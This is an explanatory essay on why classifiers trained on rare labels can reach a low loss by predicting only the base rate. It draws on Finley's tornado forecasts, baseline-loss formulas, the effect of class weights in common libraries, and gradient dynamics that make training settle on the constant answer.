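# Training classifiers on rare labels: how a low loss can hide a model that has learned only the base rate

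## How a classifier can score well by ignoring its input

A binary classifier assigns each input to one of two classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, tumour or healthy tissue, tornado or no tornado. Often one class is rare, and detecting it is usually the reason for building the classifier. A model that gives the rare class the same low probability for every input is right nearly all the time, so its accuracy is high and its average training loss is low, even though it has learned nothing about how inputs differ. Weather forecasters argued over this problem in the nineteenth century, and people who train neural networks still run into it.

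The weather case is worth telling in full, because the numbers survive. In July 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experimental programme of tornado forecasts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs what happened. From March to May, twice a day, Finley marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Pooled over the three months, the forecasts and outcomes were these:

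| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported, without comment, the percentage of forecasts that came true, which is 96.6% for the whole table. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions requires no study of the weather and scores 98.2%.

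The constant forecast makes 51 errors, one for each tornado. Finley made 95, of which 23 were missed tornadoes and 72 were false alarms. The percentage of correct forecasts counts both kinds of error equally, so he scores lower. His forecasts were still informative, since districts had a tornado 28% of the time when he marked them favourable and 0.85% of the time when he marked them unfavourable, a ratio of about 33 to one. Murphy reports two scores from 1884 that correct for lucky hits. Both give a perfect forecaster 1 and the constant forecast 0. Finley gets 0.216 on Gilbert's and 0.523 on one by the philosopher C. S. Peirce. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle was less interested in defending the forecasts than in discrediting the percentage, which he called a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". In 1889 H. H. Clayton concluded that forecasts have value only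 as far as they beat what anyone could score by stating well-known facts about the climate.

Finley's predicament is known in machine learning as the accuracy paradox, in which a model with lower accuracy can have more predictive power than one with higher accuracy. *Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer*, a systematic review, points out that if 10% of patients die, an algorithm that predicts survival for everyone has an accuracy of 0.90 but no clinical use. *Limitations in Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Imbalanced Binary Outcome Classification*, a review of models for spine surgery, treats an accuracy close to the majority class's share of the data as a rough warning sign.

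Rare classes make the paradox severe, but it also occurs without them. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, generated tables like Finley's for two, three and four classes and computed how much information the predicted class carries about the true one. At every level of accuracy, they found tables in which it carries little or none. They also re-ranked the entries in a contest to identify, from brain recordings, which of five kinds of video a person was watching. Although the classes were fairly balanced, the entry with the highest accuracy, 68.0%, ranked third on information, behind an entry with 62.2% accuracy.

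### From verdicts to probabilities

Finley made yes-or-no forecasts, but a modern classifier usually outputs probabilities, and engineers train it on a loss computed from them. The positive class is the outcome the classifier should detect, here the rare one, and all other examples are negatives. The base rate, written π, is the share of examples that are positive. In Finley's table it is 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%.

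A neural network computes a logit, a number z that can take any value, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Solving for z gives z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so the logit is the log-odds. A logit of 0 means a probability of one half, and Finley's base rate corresponds to a logit of −3.99. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one, averaged over all examples. The loss on an example is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

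A constant predictor gives every input the same probabilities. The Python library scikit-learn includes one as a baseline for comparison, *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, and its documentation states that its predictions ignore the input features. A neural network becomes a constant predictor when its output depends only on the bias, the one term in the final layer that does not vary with the input. The best constant prediction is the base rate, π, and its loss, the baseline loss, is −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π). For Finley's table that comes to 0.091, against 0.693 for a model that predicts 0.5 every time, so moving the bias from 0 to −3.99 removes 87% of the loss. The baseline loss is an average over 2,752 occasions without a tornado, each with a loss of 0.018, and 51 tornadoes, each with a loss of 4.0.

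This problem matters in practice for two kinds of classifier, probes and auxiliary heads. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on another model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally as it processes an input. The other model is usually frozen, so its parameters don't change. A probe might detect signs that a language model is handling a harmful request, which is rare in ordinary traffic. An auxiliary loss is an extra term that engineers add to a network's main training objective, usually computed from a separate output, or head, that shares layers with the main one. The total loss is the main loss plus a multiple of the auxiliary loss. If the auxiliary label is rare, its head can learn to predict only the base rate while the main task trains normally, and the total loss will still fall.

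Low outputs alone do not prove that a classifier is ignoring its input. In *Binary classification model outputs low probabilities*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, Nyakov described an anomaly detector whose outputs never exceeded 0.2. The data held 62 negatives for every positive. K. Frank replied that a network can reach a low loss on such data by almost always predicting "negative", without learning how the classes differ. That is true in general, but the base rate here was one in 63, or 1.6%. An output of 0.2 was more than twelve times that, so a model that always output the base rate would not have produced it. When an event is hard to predict, even a good model may seldom give it a probability above one half. Finley's "tornado" forecasts, for example, were right only 28% of the time.

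### Good probabilities, good separation, and the right feature

Someone who sees a low loss may conclude that the model's probabilities are calibrated, that its scores separate positives from negatives, or that it separates them using the feature the trainer intended. Only the first is true of a model that always predicts the base rate.

A classifier that ignores its input can still be calibrated. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so three in ten of the inputs given a probability of 0.3 should turn out positive. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a predictor which always outputs the overall frequencies is calibrated. Every input receives the same forecast, so the group to check is the whole population, where the frequency of positives is the base rate. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007),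 in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, found the same in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round an ideal forecaster knew the current state of the weather, while a "climatological" forecaster issued the same broad forecast every time. Both passed a standard calibration check, which tests whether outcomes spread evenly over the range of the forecasts.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that under all previously known calibration measures with a finite sample, always predicting the base rate gets an error at least as low as reporting each case's true probability, and sometimes lower. The reason is clearest for measures that group examples by predicted value. The constant predictor puts all examples into one large group, where chance deviations average out. A forecaster who uses many different probabilities has few examples at each, and the measure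 counts the noise in those small groups as miscalibration.

Separation of the classes, or discrimination, is where the constant has nothing to offer. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, measure it as the distance between a predictor and a constant prediction, which puts the constant itself at zero. How the two qualities combine in a single loss is clearest from a decomposition that Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, set out for cross-entropy and similar losses:

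loss = calibration error + uncertainty − sharpness

Uncertainty is the entropy of the labels, which depends only on the base rate. Sharpness is the reduction in loss from sorting inputs into groups whose frequencies of positives differ from the base rate. The best constant predictor always predicts the base rate, so its calibration error and sharpness are both zero and its loss equals the uncertainty. When positives are rare, the uncertainty is small, so this predictor has a low loss without distinguishing between inputs.

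Suppose Finley had forecast a 28% chance of a tornado whenever he said "tornado" and a 0.85% chance whenever he said "no tornado", which are the frequencies later observed. (This makes his forecasts look slightly better than they were, because the percentages are calculated from the same outcomes they are used to predict.) His cross-entropy would be 0.068, a quarter below the constant forecast's 0.091. Finley therefore does better than the constant forecast on cross-entropy, though he does worse on accuracy. But the difference in cross-entropy is only 0.022, and both losses are below 0.1, so someone who knows only that a loss is "under 0.1" can't tell whether the forecasts have that skill.

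Berta and colleagues show that calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible adjustment of a trained model's outputs would remove. Adjusting the outputs can therefore fix a model that separates the classes well but gives poorly calibrated probabilities. It can't make a constant predictor separate the classes, because any function of a constant is also constant.

A model can also separate the classes well by relying on the wrong features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there, so in effect it had learned one base rate per hospital. Across the pooled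 scans, such a model separates sick from healthy patients to some degree and its loss is below the baseline, though it has learned little about lungs.

Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on new data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. A constant predictor is cruder, since a shortcut at least uses a feature that predicts the label. On a balanced task, such as their toy example of telling stars from moons, a constant is wrong half the time, so its failure is obvious. When one label is rare, a constant is right on most examples and can look like a solution even though it ignores the input. Like a shortcut, it transfers poorly. A constant fitted to Finley's base rate has a loss of 2.01 on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, about three times the loss from always answering 0.5. Geirhos and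 colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its result, and the same caution applies to any result that the base rate would explain.

### Whether Goodhart's law applies

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly understood to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) lists accuracy in standard machine-learning evaluation as an example. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give a stricter definition, under which the optimisation itself must cause the relationship between the goal and its proxy to collapse.

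Accuracy meets the strict definition in Finley's case. A forecaster who wants the highest percentage correct should forecast a tornado only where its probability exceeds one half, and even in Finley's favourable districts it reached only 28%. Pressure to raise his percentage would have led Finley to drop all 100 warnings, including the 28 correct ones, and his score would have gone up.

Cross-entropy is a harder case, with two possible readings. On one reading, the loss is a proxy that training can lower without producing the detector the trainer wants. Most of the reduction comes from shifting a bias term, which does not improve detection. Geirhos and colleagues lend this reading some support when they write that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

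The trouble is that the strict categories fit badly. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four:

- In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. This can happen to someone who trains fifty probes and keeps the one with the lowest loss, but it does not explain why a single probe ends up constant.
- In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention underfitting here, which sounds right, since a constant predictor is as underfitted as a model can be. Their underfitted object, however, is the metric, a too-simple stand-in for the goal. With rare labels the metric is sound and the model is underfitted.
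- In causal Goodhart, somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal, for example by changing the metric directly.
- Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with aims of its own, and gradient descent has none.

A constant predictor also doesn't fit the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes that kind as a result of "optimizing too hard", whereas a constant predictor results from optimising too little. If the input holds any usable information, the loss can still fall. On fresh data from the same source, it can fall below the baseline only if the model uses the input, so reducing the loss further brings the model closer to the goal.

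*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so a model that has found no useful feature does best by predicting the base rate, and any other constant has a higher expected loss. The loss is therefore measuring what it should, and the mistake is to take 0.09 for a good result without comparing it to the loss from always predicting the base rate.

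For training itself, the second reading is better. It calls for comparing the loss with the baseline, whereas a faulty proxy would call for a new loss. Goodhart's law does apply when people use the raw loss as a standard for accepting models. A team that approves every probe with a loss under 0.1 will approve one that always predicts the base rate whenever positives make up 2% of the data or less. A team can also meet the standard by changing the mix of data without improving the probe's ability to detect positives, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. Going from equal numbers of positives and negatives to 99 negatives per positive lowers the baseline loss from 0.693 to 0.056.

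## Working out the loss that no learning would give

The baseline loss depends only on the labels, so anyone can compute it before training starts. If a model gives every input the same probability p, its average cross-entropy is

L(p) = −π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −π/p + (1 − π)/(1 − p). It is negative when p is below π, zero at p = π and positive above, so the best constant prediction is the base rate. Putting p = π into the formula gives the baseline loss, which is the entropy of the labels:

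H(π) = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π)

Predicting any constant p other than the base rate π raises the loss by π ln(π/p) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − p)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base rate and the prediction.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

| Base rate π | Logit of the best constant | Baseline loss H(π), nats | Reduction from 0.693 |
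|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0% |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.325 | 53% |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.056 | 92% |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.0079 | 99% |

For a base rate of 0.1 or less, π(1 + ln(1/π)) gives the baseline to within 2%.

### The first fall in the loss curve

A network that starts by outputting 0.5 for every input can remove most of its loss by learning only its output bias. If 1% of the labels are positive, a bias of −4.6 makes the network predict 1% for every input and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.056. The loss curve falls by 92% and then levels off, which is also what successful training looks like. Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, calls such curves "hockey sticks" and recommends initializing the final bias so that the network predicts the base rate from the start.

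TensorFlow's *Classification on imbalanced data*, a tutorial on detecting credit-card fraud, follows this advice. The data hold 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions, so the right bias is −6.36. The tutorial gives the expected starting loss as 0.693 without this bias and 0.01317 with it. (The second figure uses a base rate rounded up to 0.0018. The exact counts give 0.0127.)

The measured starting losses were 1.309 and 0.0121. The first is well above 0.693 because the network's random initial parameters made its outputs vary, from 0.32 to 0.84 on the first ten transactions. The second is slightly below the training split's baseline of 0.0125, even though the network had not been trained. In an earlier run of TensorFlow's tutorial *imbalanced data*, the second starting loss was 0.0087, more than a quarter below the baseline. Frauds in these data have many extreme feature values, so random parameters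 can probably give them higher outputs by luck. A loss below the baseline therefore means that the outputs depend on the input in a useful way, but the starting loss is needed to tell whether training caused this.

### Scores relative to the baseline

Dividing by the baseline makes a loss easier to interpret. The normalised score is

1 − L/H(π)

A perfect model scores 1, the best constant predictor scores 0, and a model worse than that scores below 0. When 1% of labels are positive, the best constant predictor has a loss of 0.056, so a model with a loss of 0.05 scores 1 − 0.05/0.056, or 0.107. Its loss is only about 11% lower than the constant's. The same loss would be 93% lower than the constant's on balanced labels and 85% lower at a base rate of 0.1. At a base rate of 0.001, it would be more than six times the constant's loss.

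Several fields use this score or a close relative. Click prediction usually uses the ratio L/H(π), called normalised cross-entropy. Always predicting the base rate scores 1, and lower is better. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He et al., 2014) uses this ratio because a click rate close to zero makes a low raw loss easy to reach. Its model, which combined decision trees with logistic regression, beat either method alone by over 3%. The paper describes the effect on the whole system as significant, which suggests that a small relative gain can be worth having.

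Statisticians call 1 − L/H(π) McFadden's pseudo-R². It compares the log-likelihood of a fitted model with that of an intercept-only model, which predicts the same probability for every example. Cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of examples, so 1 − L/H(π) equals McFadden's measure on the data used for fitting. Despite its name, the score is not the share of variance explained.

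The Brier skill score applies the same idea to squared error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0). The best constant prediction is again π, which has a Brier score of π(1 − π), so the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to π(1 − π). After 21 passes through the training data, the fraud detector had a cross-entropy of 0.0022 on its validation split, against a baseline of 0.0132. Its normalised score was therefore 0.83, and its Brier skill score was 0.79. The model had learned a great deal, although its cross-entropy was only 0.011 below the baseline.

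The scikit-learn library computes both scores, as *d2_log_loss_score* and *d2_brier_score*. Both take the class proportions from the labels being scored, which matters when the proportions differ between splits. Suppose 1% of the training labels are positive but 2% of the validation labels are. A model that always outputs 0.01 has a loss of 0.056 in training and 0.102 in validation. This model has fitted only the base rate, although the gap looks like overfitting. The best constant for the validation labels would have a loss of 0.098, so the model's *d2_log_loss_score* on them is −0.04.

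A negative score does not rule out good discrimination. Rearranging the decomposition by Berta and colleagues, in which the uncertainty is H(π), gives the normalised score as

(sharpness − calibration error) / H(π)

A model that separates the classes well can therefore score below zero if its probabilities are badly wrong, as can happen when it is trained with class weights.

### Several classes, or several labels

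If each example belongs to one of K classes, with frequencies π₁ to π_K, the best constant prediction is the list of those frequencies. The baseline loss is the sum of −π_k ln π_k over the classes. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when the classes are equally common. A network that initially gives each class the same probability starts with a loss of ln K, whatever the frequencies are. With three classes making up 98%, 1% and 1% of the data, its loss can fall from 1.10 to 0.11 before it has learned anything about the inputs.

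In some tasks, each example has many separate yes-or-no labels, and none, one or several of them can be "yes". Each label has its own binary baseline, and the baseline for the average loss is the average of these. The PyTorch forum post *BCEWithLogitsLoss requires using pos_weight (not needed in TensorFlow/optax)* describes an image classifier with 1,000 labels, of which about one applied to each image. The classifier quickly learned to predict "no" for every label. If the labels are equally common, each has a base rate of 0.001 and the average baseline is 0.0079.

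TensorFlow's categorical cross-entropy treats the labels as 1,000 exclusive classes, so its baseline is ln 1,000, or 6.91. The binary baseline is about 0.0079, mostly because it is averaged over the 1,000 labels. Summed over the labels, it would be 7.91.

### How class weights move the baseline

A class weight multiplies the loss of every example in a class. People usually give the rare class a larger weight so that its few examples count for more. The weights also change the baseline, by an amount that depends on how the software averages the loss.

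Let positives have weight w₁ and negatives w₀. The average weight is W = w₁π + w₀(1 − π), and positives carry a share π_w = w₁π/W of the total. If the software divides the summed loss by the number of examples, a constant prediction p has a loss of

W × [−π_w ln p − (1 − π_w) ln(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the earlier formula with π_w in place of π. The best constant is therefore π_w, and the baseline is W × H(π_w). If the software divides by the sum of the weights instead, the baseline is H(π_w).

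The "balanced" option in scikit-learn's *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight* gives each class a weight equal to the number of examples divided by K times the number in that class. Every class then has the same total weight, and the average weight is 1. The baseline is therefore ln K under either way of averaging, or 0.693 for two classes, however rare the positives are.

PyTorch's binary loss instead has a setting called pos_weight, which multiplies the loss on positives and leaves the weight on negatives at 1. PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss* recommends the ratio of negatives to positives, (1 − π)/π, so 300 negatives and 100 positives call for a weight of 3. Positives then carry half the total weight, and the average weight is 2(1 − π). By default the function divides by the number of elements rather than by the total weight, so the baseline is 2(1 − π) ln 2, which approaches 1.386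 as positives become rarer.

PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, the library's loss for exclusive classes, divides by the sum of the weights when the targets are class numbers, and by the number of examples when they are probabilities. The same weights on the same data can therefore give two baselines. With 1% positives:

| Loss | Weight on positives, negatives | Best constant | Baseline loss |
|---|---|---|---|
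| Unweighted | 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| scikit-learn's balanced weights | 50, 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| BCEWithLogitsLoss, pos_weight 10 | 10, 1 | 0.092 | 0.334 |
| BCEWithLogitsLoss, pos_weight 99 | 99, 1 | 0.5 | 1.372 |
| CrossEntropyLoss, targets as class numbers | 99, 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| CrossEntropyLoss, targets as probabilities | 99, 1 | 0.5 | 1.372 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights has a further complication, which came up in *Question about weight in CrossEntropyLoss*, another PyTorch forum thread. The sum covers only the current batch, the small group of examples that the network processes in one training step. With 1% positives, 72% of random batches of 32 contain no positive, so the large weight has no effect in them. Averaged over batches, positives carry only 21% of the weight instead of half. The best constant prediction for the average of the batch losses is then 0.21, and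 the baseline loss is 0.52. The table's values of 0.5 and 0.693 hold for the data as a whole.

The forum user with 1,000 labels set pos_weight to about 1,000 and reported that the model then learned, with logits averaging around 0. The weight had raised the baseline loss from 0.0079 to 1.39 and moved the best constant prediction to 0.5, whose logit is 0. A model that always predicted this constant would therefore also produce logits around 0. We would need to know how far the loss fell below 1.39 to tell whether the model had learned more than that.

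The fraud tutorial shows how confusing a training log can become. Its balanced weights are 289.44 for frauds and 0.50 for other transactions. A comment in the code explains that the scaling helps keep the loss "to a similar magnitude", and it does preserve the total weight. The baseline nevertheless rises from 0.0127 to 0.693, about 55-fold. TensorFlow applies the weights to the training loss but not to the validation loss, and prints the two side by side:

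| Pass through the data | Weighted training loss (baseline 0.693) | Unweighted validation loss (baseline 0.0132) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 0.0072 |
| 13 | 0.22 | 0.0798 |

After the first pass, the validation loss is about 290 times lower than the training loss. The training loss is three times what the best constant prediction would give, and the validation loss is 45% lower than its own best constant prediction would give. The training loss is so high because the network started with a bias of −6.36, which makes it predict the base rate. That suits the unweighted loss, but under balanced weights the best constant prediction is a probability of 0.5, and always predicting the base rate gives a loss of about 3.2.

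By the thirteenth pass, the training loss was 68% below its baseline, but the validation loss had risen to six times its own baseline, a normalised score of about −5. Over the same period, the AUROC on the validation split (the probability that a random fraud scores above a random legitimate transaction) rose from 0.953 to 0.988. The network had become better at ranking transactions, but the weights in the loss had pushed its probabilities far too high. A weighted loss can't be compared with an unweighted one, and each is hard to interpret without its own baseline.

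Label smoothing, another option in PyTorch's CrossEntropyLoss, raises both the baseline and the lowest possible loss. It replaces each label with a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all classes. At a base rate of 0.01 and a smoothing of 0.1, the baseline rises from 0.056 to 0.224, and even a model that outputs the smoothed labels exactly has a loss of 0.199. The denominator of the normalised score should then be the difference between these two losses, which is only 0.026.

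### Before a run

Four steps are enough to put the baseline on the loss plot.

1. Count the positives and negatives in each split, after any filtering, and leave out labels that the loss function skips. The expected base rate is not good enough for a small split. In a validation set of 1,000 examples, each additional positive raises the loss of a model that always outputs 0.01 by 0.0046. If the set happens to hold 13 positives when 10 were expected, that model's loss is 0.070 and not 0.056.

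2. Compute the baseline for the loss that will appear on the plot. The safest way is to pass the actual labels through the actual loss function, with every logit set to ln(π/(1 − π)), or to ln(π_w/(1 − π_w)) if there are class weights. This picks up the software's averaging rule automatically. For an auxiliary head, multiply the result by the factor on the auxiliary loss to see how little of the total is at stake.

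3. Check the figure with a short training run in which every input is zero. Karpathy recommends such a run to find out whether a model extracts any information from its input. Its loss should settle near the computed baseline. If it settles somewhere else, the weights or the averaging probably differ from what the calculation assumed.

4. Draw the baseline as a horizontal line, one for each split and each loss. A logarithmic axis helps, because on a linear axis from 0 to 0.7 the difference between 0.056 and 0.050 takes up less than 1% of the height. Plot averages over a whole split. A model that always outputs 0.01 has a loss of 0.010 on any batch without positives, so with batches of 32 it would appear to beat the baseline of 0.056 about 72% of the time.

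## Why training reaches the constant answer first, and when it stays there

A linear probe (logistic regression) is the simplest case, because a few lines of algebra describe how it trains. The probe computes a logit z = w·x + b from an input x, where w holds one weight per feature and b is the output bias. The label y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and p is the predicted probability of a positive. Under cross-entropy, each example contributes (p − y)x to the gradient for the weights and p − y to the gradient for the bias, and the full gradient is the average of these contributions.

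Suppose the weights and the bias all start at zero, so that p is 0.5 for every input. If the share of positives, π, is 1%, the gradient for the bias is 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49. If the features have an overall mean of zero, the gradient for the weights is −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean inputs of the positives and negatives. With class means one unit apart, its size is 0.0099, about 50 times smaller than the gradient for the bias. On balanced data, the gradient for the bias would be zero, and the gradient for the weights would have a size of 0.25.

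Gradient descent therefore changes almost only the bias in its first steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 110 steps to achieve 89% of the loss reduction possible from adjusting the bias. By then, the weight on a feature with unit variance has moved less than a tenth of the way to its final value.

### Gradient and curvature at the constant

Once the bias reaches ln(π/(1 − π)), the probe outputs π for every input and the gradient for the bias is zero. The gradient for the weights is now the average of (π − y)x. The average of πx is π times the overall mean, πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀, and the average of yx is πμ₁. Subtracting gives

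π[πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀] − πμ₁ = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The only gradient moving the probe away from the constant answer is thus the distance between the class means, multiplied by π(1 − π). That factor is 0.25 for balanced classes and 0.0099 at a base rate of 0.01, about 25 times smaller. A small step lowers the loss in proportion to the square of the gradient, so the loss initially falls about 640 times more slowly than with balanced classes.

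The curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as a weight moves, shrinks by the same factor. Each example contributes p(1 − p) times its squared feature value. At the constant answer, p equals π for every example, so the curvature for one centred feature with variance σ² is π(1 − π)σ².

Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature. The factor π(1 − π) cancels, so the step is (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² whatever the base rate. Second-order solvers, which use or estimate the curvature, therefore leave the constant answer quickly. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate, so its step keeps that factor. The table is for one feature with unit variance and class means one unit apart, with the loss near the constant answer approximated by a parabola.

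| Base rate π | Gradient and curvature | Gradient descent steps to half the final weight (learning rate 0.1) | Weight after one Newton step | The same with an L2 penalty of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 700 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 6,900 | 1 | 0.09 |

A larger learning rate would help once the model has reached the constant answer, because the curvature there is low enough to make large steps safe. But the same rate can overshoot at the start of training, when p is 0.5 and the curvature is 25 times higher.

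### Why a fixed penalty suppresses a rare signal

The last column of the table shows the effect of an L2 penalty, a term (λ/2)w² that engineers add to the loss to keep weights small. It adds λ to the curvature and nothing to the gradient at w = 0, so one Newton step gives

w = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀) / (π(1 − π)σ² + λ)

With λ = 0.01 and balanced classes, the penalty shrinks the weight only slightly, to 0.25/0.26, or about 96%, of its unpenalized size. At a base rate of 0.01, it shrinks the weight to 0.0099/0.0199, or about half, and at 0.001 to 9%. The feature separates the classes equally well in all three cases.

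An L1 penalty, λ|w|, can keep the probe at exactly the constant answer. A weight moves away from zero only if the gradient of the loss there exceeds λ in magnitude. In this example, the gradient at a base rate of 0.01 is 0.0099, just under a penalty of 0.01, so the best weight is zero.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether the software adds it to the average loss or the summed loss. The calculation above uses the average loss, so collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the penalty's effect. Scikit-learn's logistic regression uses the summed loss, so the penalty should be compared with nπ(1 − π), which for a rare class is roughly the number of positives. At the default strength of 1 and with a hundred positives, the penalty would shrink the weight in this example by only 1%.

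### The constant comes first in deeper networks and in people

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) studies the same order of events in larger models. Its "optimal constant solution" is the best constant prediction, and its main analysis uses squared error.

Their theory concerns two-layer linear networks, which learn separate input-output patterns, each at a speed that depends on how strongly the pattern appears in the data. A bias acts like an extra feature that equals 1 for every example, so it strengthens the pattern "same output for every example", even if the bias starts at zero. Their theorem gives conditions under which this constant pattern is the strongest, so that the network learns it fastest.

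The result requires every example to have the same total similarity to the rest of the data, in both its input and its labels, which is a narrower condition than the paper's title suggests. Rare classes don't meet it, because at a base rate of 1% a positive shares its class with 1% of examples and a negative with 99%. The logistic-regression calculation is therefore the better guide for rare labels. Rubruck and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't need this condition. They calculate how a small training step on one example changes the output for another, and find that a bias term contributes equally to every pair of examples. An error that all examples share therefore disappears quickly. A bias term in the output layer acts at once, but one in the input layer acts more slowly because its effect has to pass through small initial weights.

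In their experiments, networks learned a hierarchy of labels, in which some labels applied to many inputs and others to few. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, were trained on handwritten digits from eight classes. Early in training, they gave nearly the same output for every input, and that output came close to the optimal constant before the networks began to tell the digits apart. The same pattern appeared with colour photographs, other losses and tasks that had no hierarchy.

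Removing the biases stopped the early constant phase in linear networks but not in convolutional ones. Rubruck and colleagues suspected that the images were acting as a bias, since all digits look somewhat alike. When they placed each class in a separate part of a larger image, so the classes no longer overlapped, the constant phase disappeared. The linear probe's weights also act like additional biases if its features do not average to zero, because the initial gradient for the weights then includes a term of (0.5 − π) times the mean input. Subtracting each feature's mean before training removes that term.

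People showed a similar pattern. Over three days of training with feedback, participants learned which plants grow on which planets, a disguised version of the same hierarchy. At first they became worse at rejecting the broadest labels, those at the top of the hierarchy, and a second group of participants showed the same dip. Linear networks without biases learned the task without it, so the dip is not inevitable in this task. We can't tell from this experiment whether the dip in people comes from something like a bias term or from similarities between the pictures.

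### When learning the common class raises the loss on the rare one

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) trained a network on two classes in a ratio of 60 to 1, using gradient descent on the full data set. Within the first pass, recall rose to 1 on the common class and fell to 0 on the rare one. They call this the minority initial drop.

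Their explanation compares the two classes' gradients. Let g₁ be the positives' contribution to the gradient and g₀ the negatives'. A small step against the total, g₁ + g₀, changes the positives' loss in proportion to

−|g₁|² (1 + C cos α)

where C is |g₀|/|g₁| and α is the angle between the two gradients. The positives' loss falls only if 1 + C cos α is above zero. When the gradients are equally long, this holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. Early in training C is roughly the ratio of negatives to positives. At 60 to 1, an angle of more than about 91° is enough to make the positives' loss rise.

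In a linear probe, the bias guarantees such an angle, because positives push the bias up and negatives push it down. With one centred feature, class means one unit apart and all parameters at zero, the angle is about 135°, and the positives' loss rises steeply. When the probe reaches the constant answer, the two pushes on the bias cancel exactly. By then C has fallen to about 0.7, and a small step from there lowers the loss of both classes. The initial drop in the linear probe is therefore just the bias moving to the base rate.

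A model with zero recall may still rank examples better than chance. Recall here counts the positives for which the network scores the positive class above the negative class. A network whose bias has fallen far enough flags no examples, even if it already scores most positives above most negatives.

Francazi and colleagues tested a remedy that divides each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two. With small enough steps, this lowers the loss on both classes unless the gradients are exactly opposed. In the 60-to-1 experiment, it beat ordinary gradient descent's best result from 3,500 passes within about 200.

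The remedy failed with small random batches, which people usually use to train networks. A small batch holds few positives, so the direction of their average gradient is noisy, and rescaling the gradient's length does not correct this. The useful part of the rescaled gradient is too small by an amount inversely proportional to the number of positives in the batch. The drop disappeared when Francazi and colleagues compensated for this shortfall, and also when they filled every batch with equal numbers from each class. They point out that the ratio of gradients causes the drop, rather than the ratio of class sizes. A class that is merely harder to learn can show the same drop.

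### How long the rare class takes to catch up

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, compare a model trained on all the data with one trained only on the majority. They prove that each solution for the full data lies close to a solution for the majority alone if the minority's part of the loss has a small enough gradient and curvature. With an 11-million-parameter image network and a minority of about 3%, the distance between the two solutions was 0.6% of the size of the parameters, but gradient descent took an average of 469 passes through the data to cover that distance.

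The proof requires a solution for the majority examples alone, with clear curvature in the loss around it. Without regularisation, no such solution exists when the minority is the entire positive class of a binary classifier, because a model trained only on negatives can keep reducing its loss by lowering its bias. The result applies more naturally to a rare subgroup or to one rare class among many.

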